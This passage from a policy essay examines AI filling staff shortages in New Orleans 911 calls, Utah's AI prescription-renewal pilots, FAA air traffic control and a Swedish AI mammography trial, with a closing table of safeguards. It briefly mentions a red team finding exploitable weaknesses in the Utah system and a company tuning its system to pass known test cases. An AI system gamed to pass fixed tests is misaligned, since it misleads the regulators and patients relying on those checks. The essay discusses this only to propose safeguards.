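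New Orleans uses AI on emergency calls themselves, within much tighter limits. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes a tool that works only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of a crash that someone has already reported. The tool asks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give an update; otherwise, it passes the call to a person. The agency that runs the city's 911 service has used the tool for about two years.

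This is close to using AI only on unfilled shifts, although the cause is not necessarily a shortage. A bad crash on a busy road can produce dozens of calls in a few minutes, which would overwhelm even a fully staffed center. The main danger is that the system could mistake a separate emergency, such as a passenger having a stroke in a nearby car, for the crash. Such mistakes should be rare because the tool answers so few kinds of call, but confirming that would require an error rate, not just the agency's description of its safeguards.

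The problem in New Orleans was the public reaction. In July 2026 a newspaper headline said that AI would answer 911 calls instead of a human. One commenter asked what would happen to a caller who pretended to order a pizza, a way of asking for help when an abuser is listening. The agency replied that the tool was not replacing anyone and did not handle other kinds of call. The objection still matters for centers that let AI answer a wider range of calls, since a system trained on ordinary requests could easily mistake such a call for a prank or a wrong number.

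### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in such medical decisions. A patient answers the chatbot's questions online, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy, or refer the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

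Utah gave general reasons for the Doctronic waiver. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions lighter workloads for clinicians, fewer interruptions in treatment and better access to care. The state explicitly cited a shortage when it gave a second company, Legion, a waiver for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the department's fact sheet, most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

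Both systems do only a narrow part of a doctor's job. Neither can start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic covers nearly 200 common medicines, but Medical Economics (2026) notes that the pilot leaves out drugs that need regular laboratory checks. Legion's system can't renew antipsychotics, and it must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy.

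At launch, the evidence of Doctronic's reliability was mostly expert opinion. The state had several medical professionals review the plan and adopted many of their suggested changes. The main testing happens on patients during the pilot, with supervision loosening over three phases. In phase one, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every renewal soon afterward, and in phase three they check only a random sample.

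Before the checks on Legion loosen, doctors must agree with it on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These targets are stricter than those for many AI deployments, but agreement is a weak measure when most requests are safe to approve. If doctors would refuse only two of the first 250 renewals, a program that approved everything would agree with them 99.2% of the time and pass the first stage despite missing both dangerous cases.

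The 1,250 reviewed renewals are also too few to rule out rare harm. Even if doctors found no serious errors in them, the rule of thumb used for Aurora's trucks would still allow a true rate of up to 3/1,250, or about one in 417. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be up to 240 serious errors.

Early results from Doctronic were reassuring but limited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. The disagreements generally involved mild risks, and the system tended to be too cautious. The state removed one drug from the program. By May 2026 it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but an outside team that tried to make the system fail had found possible weaknesses, according to KPCW's *Medical licensing board calls for suspension of Utah pilot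 program using AI* (2026). A patient who lies to get a drug might exploit such weaknesses.

The dispute has been much more about who should supervise the system than about its errors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterward, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the program. State officials refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program, though the state's slides also list a health care AI advisory group that includes several doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

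Federal and state laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signaled it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Utah has received about 40 proposals for new health care pilots.

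As long as doctors review every renewal, the program does little to relieve a shortage of doctors. If each review takes two minutes, 1,000 renewals take a doctor about 33 hours. Checking a random 5% of them would take under two hours. Almost all of the relief comes from removing checks, so the places with the fewest doctors have the most to gain from removing them early. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes that AI will take over many routine tasks and let each doctor manage thousands more patients. That would also leave less supervision for each patient.

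### Air traffic control

The United States has a serious shortage of air traffic controllers, but it has not put AI in charge of aircraft. In April 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was about 3,500 fully certified controllers short of its target, and many controllers were working mandatory overtime and six-day weeks (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to hire 2,300 air traffic controllers in budget request*). *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* (FAA) shows that overtime rose from 2.4% in 2008 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million.

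The size of the air traffic controller shortage depends on a disputed formula. In May 2026 the FAA cut its staffing target from 14,633 to 12,563, which reduced the gap to about 1,600 controllers without adding anyone. The change followed a review that Congress had required, and the controllers' union rejects the FAA's model (Tuquero, 2026, *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*). Most of the cut probably comes from a new estimate of how much of their time controllers can spend on duty. Anyone who justifies AI by a shortage should say which target they are using, because an agency can shrink the shortage by lowering the target.

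The FAA responded mainly by hiring and paying more. It took on 2,028 trainees in fiscal 2025, the most since 2008, raised starting pay at its academy by nearly 30% and paid bonuses that kept almost 400 controllers from retiring. Training limits how quickly hiring can help, because new controllers need two to three years to qualify and the FAA expects to lose 743 academy students in 2026, compared with 2,200 planned hires.

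AI has come into the system at a safer point, before planes take off. In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build software that predicts congestion and adjusts schedules and routes in advance. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) puts the contract at $875 million. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) lists fewer delays, better traffic flow and more capacity as aims. It mentions a lighter workload for controllers, but not the controller shortage.

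Alaska Airlines has used the company's software since 2021 to suggest routes to the dispatchers who plan flights, and says this saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The dispatchers still choose the routes. Skeptics doubt that the software can scale up from one airline to the whole country's airspace, and the fuel savings are evidence of efficiency, not safety. But a poor plan made hours before departure leaves controllers time to correct it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would give controllers information and would be "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

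The argument that immature AI is better than an empty post is much weaker in air traffic control than in an emergency call center. When the FAA lacks controllers, it orders overtime or cuts flights, so an unfilled post mostly leads to tired staff and delays. An AI system that directed planes with even a small rate of serious errors would be worse than a delay. Tired controllers also make mistakes, so the shortage does affect safety, but the FAA can lower that risk by cutting more flights.

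The shortage has not even led to the use of scheduling software, which carries far less risk, and local managers still make schedules by hand. Controllers spend an average of four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. The FAA believes that better scheduling could raise this to more than five hours, enough to meet its staffing target. That would mean 25% more time on demanding work, and an expert whom Tuquero interviewed said the union would have to bargain over scheduling changes. As at AT&T, adoption would require changes beyond the technology itself.

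### Breast screening, where testing came first

Screening programs in much of Europe have two radiologists examine each mammogram, and many programs are short of radiologists. In Sweden, researchers ran a randomized trial of about 106,000 women to test whether AI could safely reduce this work. The software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score in the highest range, and one radiologist read each of the others with the help of AI. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

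*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison matters most because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the radiologists missed.

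Earlier results from the trial showed 44% fewer readings. A clinic with 10,000 mammograms would need about 11,200 readings instead of 20,000, so it could keep up even if a third of its radiologists were missing. The saving applies only to reading mammograms, not to biopsies or talking to patients.

The trial compared AI with a properly staffed service, so a health authority that adopts the method knows that it is at least as good as two radiologists. The authority would have learned almost nothing about the AI's quality from a comparison with unread mammograms. At least one radiologist examined every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI can work without radiologists.

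Screening is easier to test than emergency work because a mammogram can wait a few days for a second opinion, but call centers could use a similar design. A center with an AI call-taker could randomly send half of its non-emergency calls to the AI and half to people, then have experienced staff listen to all the recordings and count the emergencies each group missed. Random assignment is also a fair way to decide which callers reach a person when there aren't enough staff to answer every call.

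### Signs that a role is next

AI is most likely to enter an understaffed role by taking on its routine tasks, in places where the work can't wait and officials can waive the rules. The table lists signs that this is happening, with a safeguard for each.

| Sign | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cite a shortage to justify an exemption | Psychiatric drug renewals in Utah | Measure what happens now when posts are empty, and compare the AI with a staffed service too |
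| Staff can't turn work away when they are overloaded | Emergency calls | Let the AI act only when everyone is busy, and count how often it does |
| An agency separates routine requests from the rest | Non-emergency calls in Lake County | Limit what the AI may decide, and check its calls for hidden emergencies |
| The plan is to check fewer cases over time | Both Utah pilots | Add test cases with known dangers before reducing checks |
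| Budgeted posts disappear after the AI arrives | A dozen nursing jobs at Montefiore | Set a minimum number of staff |

Reviewers could fix the main weakness in Utah's agreement targets by testing the system on 200 invented patients who should not get a renewal, such as one with a dangerous drug interaction. If the system referred all 200 to a doctor, its true miss rate for such cases would probably be below 1.5%. The 250 real requests in Legion's first stage may include only two or three dangerous ones, too few to learn much from. Reviewers would need to keep inventing new cases, since a company could adjust its system to pass the old ones.

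Each supervisor also needs a limit on how much AI work they oversee. A doctor who reviews 30 prescription renewals an hour has two minutes for each. At 120 an hour, the doctor has 30 seconds, barely enough to read the patient's list of drugs. Regulators could set the limit when they grant the exemption, before the company has customers waiting.

Utah limits each waiver to 12 months, which forces the state to review the results before it continues. The review works best if someone outside the office that granted the waiver does it, because that office may not want to admit that the experiment failed. The medical board could do it, but it only advises the state, and it would not be neutral either because it has already asked for Doctronic's suspension.

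A minimum staffing rule protects against AI gradually going from filling gaps to replacing people. In the call center example, requiring people to cover at least 80% of shifts would keep the number of emergencies caught at 92 or more. But a center that advertises every job at good pay and still can't fill 80% of its shifts would break the rule through no fault of its own. Penalizing centers that cut posts or stop advertising them would be fairer, and would leave the AI in place where people can't be found.
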